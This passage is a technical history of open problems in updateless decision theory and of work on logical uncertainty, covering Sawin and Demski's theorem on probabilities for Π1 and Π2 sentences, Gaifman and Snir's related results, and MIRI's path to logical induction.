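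In 2023 Dai challenged the comparison with a rock, arguing that the weaker party's behavior depends on the stronger party's algorithm, whereas a rock would be the same whoever approached it. The Predictor makes its forecast by reasoning about the agent, roughly as follows. The agent runs UDT1.1, which doesn't update on what it observes but does update on what it calculates. With enough computing power, it will simulate the Predictor, learn the forecast, and then prefer two boxes to one whatever the forecast was. The Predictor should therefore expect the agent to take two boxes. The human who writes $9 can reason in the same way that the opponent will simulate the human's choice, treat it as settled and play the best response, whatever sum the human picks. If the stronger party had run a different algorithm, the Predictor and the human would have behaved differently.

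This seems the better account of the two puzzles, and it explains why an agent can lose by knowing more. Nesov was also less dismissive later, and in a reply to Dai preferred a version of the "agent simulates predictor" problem in which the agent may choose not to simulate the Predictor, or may ignore the result. In that version, whether one party's behavior depends on the other's isn't fixed in advance, because either can act to keep some fact about itself from the other.

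Dai's diagnosis suggests the remedy of making the agent updateless about mathematics as well as observations. In a comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), the forum member jessicata described such an agent. When it gains by doing so, it commits to a policy early in "logical time", before it has calculated very much, so that even a predictor with little computing power can tell what it will do. It would take one box, and it could hold out for $5 in the demand game. But it can't base its policy on what it would have learned by calculating further, and it needs a rule for how early to commit. Dai called the remedy "seemingly obvious" and said that how to apply it without causing other trouble was still an open problem.

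### Games between different programs

The fifth problem on the list was the general case of games between agents that know each other's full code but have different interests and different programs. An exchange in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows how hard even small cases could be. A reader proposed a Prisoner's Dilemma between the halting-oracle agent and an opponent that cooperates if and only if the other player makes the same move. Slepnev posted an eight-step argument that the agent would find no usable proofs and give up, and that the opponent would defect, but the reader found a fatal mistake in it.

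While trying to repair it, Slepnev proved a lemma about the first action the agent checks when it plays chicken. Here, a is that action and S is the formal system.

1. If S proves that the agent won't take a, the agent takes a. S can establish this by reading the agent's code.
2. If S proves that the agent won't take a, then S also proves that it has proved this.
3. By steps 1 and 2, S then proves that the agent does take a.
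4. So S has proved both that the agent takes a and that it doesn't, and S is inconsistent.

Slepnev expected the same to hold for the second action checked. A reader tried to prove this but got only the weaker result that adding the statement "S is consistent" to S would make S inconsistent. Neither result established what the two players would do.

### Payoffs that can't be proved

The fourth problem has no opponent. Action A pays $5 and action B pays $10. Whichever the agent takes, it also gets $1 if anyone ever proves that PA is inconsistent. B is better, but no program can calculate the total and be sure to stop, since it might wait forever for a proof of inconsistency. Slepnev's proof-searching agent fails too, because it needs a theorem giving the exact payoff of each action. Proving that B pays exactly $10 would amount to proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do if it is consistent,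 and proving that B pays $11 would amount to proving that PA is inconsistent.

Nesov proposed letting the agent use weaker theorems. It can prove that A pays $5 or $6 and that B pays $10 or $11, so B's worst result beats A's best. Slepnev still wanted a mechanical procedure that arrives at this answer. He reminded Nesov that a patch of Dai's had failed and that his own earlier algorithm couldn't handle the case, then warned onlookers that the exchange referred to a lot of earlier discussion on the mailing list.

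A commenter whose name no longer appears on the thread changed the bonuses to show how little the weaker theorems would achieve. The new bonuses depended on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Action A pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves that P and NP are different. Action B pays $10, plus $5 if anyone ever proves that they are the same. The agent can prove that A pays $5 or $11 and that B pays $10 or $15. B has the higher minimum and the higher maximum, but most computer scientists expect P and NP to be different, and the commenter thought A was probably the better choice. If a proof that they are the same is impossible, A is better whenever the chance of a proof that they differ is above five in six. To use this rule, the agent has to assign a probability to a mathematical statement that it can neither prove nor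 refute.

Slepnev and Nesov disagreed about how far probabilities belonged in UDT. Nesov said that the proof-searching programs weren't implementations of UDT, because they left out the probabilities over all possible world-programs. Slepnev didn't count any particular prior as part of UDT, which can run on any prior it is given. JGWeissman, another reader of Slepnev's post, pointed out that even the easy examples rest on an unstated guess about mathematics. In its most general form, UDT weights worlds by the Solomonoff prior, which favors simpler programs and can't be computed exactly. People who work through counterfactual mugging give heads and tails equal weight only because they see no reason for the prior to favor either. They are using their uncertainty about the prior in place of the prior itself, and JGWeissman wanted a systematic way to handle and reduce that uncertainty.

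## Sawin and Demski's theorem and MIRI's later work

An updateless agent that can't prove how much utility its actions would yield has to use probabilities, which Dai left to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Writing one requires finding a program that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences it hasn't proved. Sawin's documented work is on this part of the problem.

### Why a program can only approach coherence

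MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two things such a program should do. If two claims about the output of a long computation can't both be true, the program should recognize this before it can run the computation, and give them probabilities that add up to at most 1. It should also learn from frequencies, so after seeing that about a tenth of the digits of pi are 7s, it should give a probability of roughly 10% to the claim that the 10^100th digit is a 7.

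Logicians use a stricter standard, called coherence. An assignment of probabilities is coherent with PA if every theorem of PA gets probability 1 and, for any two incompatible sentences, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. According to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), a MIRI paper, the philosopher Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete theories. Each of these theories extends PA, is consistent and, for every sentence, contains either it or its negation. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the theories that contain it.

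No program can calculate a coherent assignment. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give roughly the following proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. If a program could calculate one, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, whichever leaves everything kept so far with a positive joint probability. At least one of the two always does, and the program can find one by calculating the probabilities more and more precisely. The sentences kept would form a complete, consistent extension of PA that a program can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

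A program can still approach coherence by revising its probabilities. Mercier and colleagues start with the theorems of PA and go through all other sentences, adding each one unless the theory so far refutes it. A program can't confirm that no refutation exists, but it can include a sentence until it finds one, and it revises its decision about any given sentence only finitely many times. Averaging several theories built from different starting points gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

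### The July 2013 workshop

Demski, then at the University of Southern California, had proposed a scheme of this kind. It builds a theory by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. From July 8 to 14, 2013, eight people met in Berkeley to work on this scheme and on the obstacles that Löb's theorem creates for self-modifying systems. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Sawin, Demski and Yudkowsky among them.

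Demski's scheme generalizes poorly. For example, the Goldbach conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A random theory may claim that a counterexample exists without naming one, and no finite number of checked cases contradicts that claim. Suppose the scheme gives a 30% chance to theories that contain the conjecture, and a 10% chance to theories that deny it but agree with every individual case. Then checking more cases can never raise confidence in the conjecture above 30/(30 + 10) = 75%.

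One possible remedy, requiring probability 1 for any general statement whose instances are all certain, is too strong. PA can verify each instance of a true Π1 sentence by calculation, so every true Π1 sentence would get probability 1. So would any true sentence of the form "there is a number for which this Π1 property holds", then general statements about those, and so on, until every true sentence of arithmetic had probability 1 and every false one 0. By Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, so no program could even approach these probabilities, however long it ran.

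As a compromise, Demski required convergence to 1 only for true Π1 sentences, which state that a checkable property holds of every number. The Goldbach conjecture has this form. So does the statement that PA is consistent, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. A program that met the requirement would assign probabilities approaching 1 to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. In Slepnev's bonus problem, it would come to assign a probability close to 1 to the statement that action B pays exactly $10.

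### The theorem and a proof

The drawback appears one level up, among the Π2 sentences, which state that for every number there is another that has a checkable relation to it. The twin prime conjecture is an example, because it states that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. The statement that P and NP are different is also Π2. It means that for every program and polynomial time limit, there is a logic puzzle that the program fails to solve correctly within the limit, and anyone can check such a failure by brute force.

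Sawin and Demski's report, which MIRI released in December 2014, shows that convergence on the true Π1 sentences forces very low probabilities on some true Π2 sentences. Its abstract also assumes "some plausible coherence properties". Two weak ones are enough. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that a program calculates for sentence φ at stage n, and suppose that:

- Pₙ(φ) approaches 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.
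- If PA proves that φ and ψ can't both be true, any excess of Pₙ(φ) + Pₙ(ψ) over 1 shrinks to nothing as n grows.
- Pₙ(φ) + Pₙ(not φ) approaches 1 for every sentence φ.

Then some true Π2 sentence has a probability that keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0. If that probability converges, it converges to 0.

One short proof uses an arithmetic sentence about the program's own probabilities, built with Gödel's method of self-reference. Let D be the sentence "for every positive integer k, there is a stage m later than k at which Pₘ(D) is below 1/k".

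1. D is a Π2 sentence, because running the program is enough to check whether Pₘ(D) is below 1/k.
2. Suppose D is false. Then for some k, Pₘ(D) is at least 1/k at every stage after k. Let S be the sentence stating this. S is a true Π1 sentence, so Pₙ(S) approaches 1.
3. PA proves that S and D can't both be true. Since Pₙ(S) approaches 1, Pₙ(D) must approach 0.
4. But if S is true, Pₙ(D) never falls below 1/k after stage k. This is a contradiction, so D is true.
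5. Because D is true, its probability falls below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every smaller fraction, at later and later stages. The probability of "not D" therefore keeps returning arbitrarily close to 1, although "not D" is false.

The same argument, with a fixed threshold such as one in a thousand in place of 1/k, gives a true sentence whose limiting probability, if it has one, is at most that threshold. This matches the abstract's phrase "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities", while MIRI mentioned limits of zero in its summary of the workshop. MIRI also called the theorem the workshop's primary result there. Demski credited the result to Sawin, and a participant in MIRI's workshops later called it "Will Sawin's Pi1-Pi2 Theorem".

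D is an artificial sentence, and the argument gives no reason to think the program would go wrong about twin primes or P versus NP. The result is still awkward for UDT, because the agent was given probabilities so that it could be partly right about questions it can't settle, and here it approaches certainty in a falsehood. An agent that actually assigned a sentence probability 0 couldn't recover by updating, because no evidence with positive probability can raise a probability of 0.

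Demski thought some of these failures might be tolerable, but also looked for a way to avoid them by weakening coherence. The usual argument for coherence is that a gambler with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. That argument assumes the bets are eventually settled, but there may be no finite calculation that settles a bet on a Π2 sentence. Marcello Herreshoff, another participant, suggested drawing only Π1 sentences when building the random theory. Many theories would then contain neither D nor its negation, so both could have low probabilities, and a low probability for D would mean that the program was undecided. This gives up the third condition in the list above. It may also be too limiting, as Demski suspected, and it fits UDT badly because the formula for EU(f) needs probabilities that add up to 1 over all histories, which a program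 with gaps doesn't supply.

### Had Gaifman and Snir already proved it?

Forum members later discussed whether the theorem was a special case of one by Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. Gaifman and Snir proved a similar-looking result, that there is a consistent Π2 sentence to which every definable probability assigns 0, where "definable" means that a formula of arithmetic can specify the numbers. At least two members who looked into it thought it was probably a different theorem. The argument in the thread was that Sawin's result concerns computable distributions, whereas Gaifman and Snir's distributions can't be defined in arithmetic.

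That reply needs a qualification. Gaifman and Snir use a language with two parts, arithmetic and a few "empirical" symbols, which might stand for the results of an endless series of coin tosses. Their probabilities are undefinable over the whole language, because they assign 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. But Gaifman and Snir call a probability definable if its values on simple empirical sentences are definable, and on those sentences a fair coin's probabilities are computable.

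The conclusion is still correct. In Gaifman and Snir's setting, every true Π2 sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, so nothing like D can arise. The sentence that gets probability 0 says that the coin tosses encode the truths of arithmetic, with heads on toss n exactly when sentence number n is true. If a definable probability gave this sentence a positive value, one could define arithmetical truth by picking out each n for which the sentence and heads on toss n have a positive probability of holding together, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Gaifman and Snir were studying a reasoner who knows all of arithmetic but is uncertain about the world, whereas Sawin and Demski study uncertainty about arithmetic itself.

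Another theorem in the same paper is closer in method. Given any definable probability, Gaifman and Snir construct a sequence of tosses that keeps doing roughly what that probability rates as less likely. However long the pattern has held, the probability that it holds at the next toss stays below 1/2 + 1/k, for a whole number k fixed in advance. With k = 10, the probability that it holds for 20 tosses is below 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%, and the probability that it holds forever is 0. Yet the pattern is consistent, and a reasoner using that probability in a world that followed the pattern would never learn to expect it. Like D, the pattern is built from the probabilities it defeats. Gaifman and Snir credit the idea of using such a diagonal argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

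### From the workshops to logical induction

In September 2013, MIRI held a workshop on decision theory. Dai, Drescher and Slepnev attended, and the group made "some progress on formalizing updateless decision theory", but Sawin is not listed as a participant. He returned in December for a week-long workshop on Löb's theorem, probabilistic logic and the connection between logic and probability. His recorded contribution to MIRI therefore concerns the probabilities UDT would need, and there is no sign that he worked on its rule for choosing actions.

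The December group took up a problem that the July theorem doesn't address. Suppose a program is given that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have some property, and a formula too long to calculate picks out one of those numbers. The program should assign a probability of about 90% to the claim that this number has the property, but Demski's scheme assigns about 50%. The scheme can learn a general rule, including one about frequencies, without applying the frequency sensibly to a single case.

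By 2016, MIRI could say that its work over the previous year had achieved each of its two aims separately, but that achieving both together was hard. *Inductive Coherence*, whose authors include Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein and Demski, dealt with the first aim, which was to recognize that claims exclude each other before calculating which is true. Demski's earlier approach gave probability 1 at stage n to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. That guarantees coherence eventually, but it doesn't by itself produce sensible probabilities for claims whose proofs are longer than n.

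Later in 2016, MIRI researchers published logical induction, which achieves both aims. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and if Pₙ(φ) is 50%, anyone can buy or sell that share on day n for 50 cents. It requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could sell one for digit after digit and pay out only 10 cents per share on average, so the price has to move toward 10 cents.

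The same reasoning applies to a Π1 sentence that is true but unprovable, such as the consistency of PA. If its price approached 100 cents, shares in the claim that PA is inconsistent would become almost free. A trader could buy one at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, and own an unlimited number for less than a dollar. PA never refutes the claim that it is inconsistent, so it never rules out that all those shares will pay. The criterion counts this as unlimited profit at limited risk and forbids it, so the price of consistency settles below 100 cents.

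So logical induction avoids Sawin and Demski's theorem by giving up its first assumption, that the program approaches certainty on every true Π1 sentence. In exchange, no true sentence ends up with probability 0, because a trader could otherwise buy up cheap shares in that sentence in the same way. The program's probabilities do approach 1 for weaker claims, such as that PA has no contradiction among proofs up to any length a program can specify. For an agent with finite time, that may be nearly as useful. The July theorem may have led MIRI to this choice, since Demski worked on both the theorem and *Inductive Coherence*, but the connection is less clear than the mathematical fit suggests.

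In 2026, Mercier and colleagues described how a computable probability function could learn logically as an unsolved problem. They came to it through Putnam's work on inductive logic and cite neither Sawin and Demski nor any other work from MIRI. Logical induction seems a good candidate for what they want, but one of their objections applies to it. When a program reaches a probability only in the limit, there is no general guarantee, at any finite stage, of how close the current value is to the final one. They suggest requiring less than full coherence, for example only that an agent that has learned both A and that A implies B should conclude B.

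An updateless agent would need more than good prices. As the market learns how the agent's program behaves, the price of "the agent takes this action" falls toward 0 for any action the agent rejects. A probability conditional on that sentence then becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers, which the trading requirement barely constrains. Logical induction also doesn't determine how early the agent should commit to a policy in the "agent simulates predictor" problem. Very early prices are close to arbitrary, but late ones may already reflect the Predictor's forecast.
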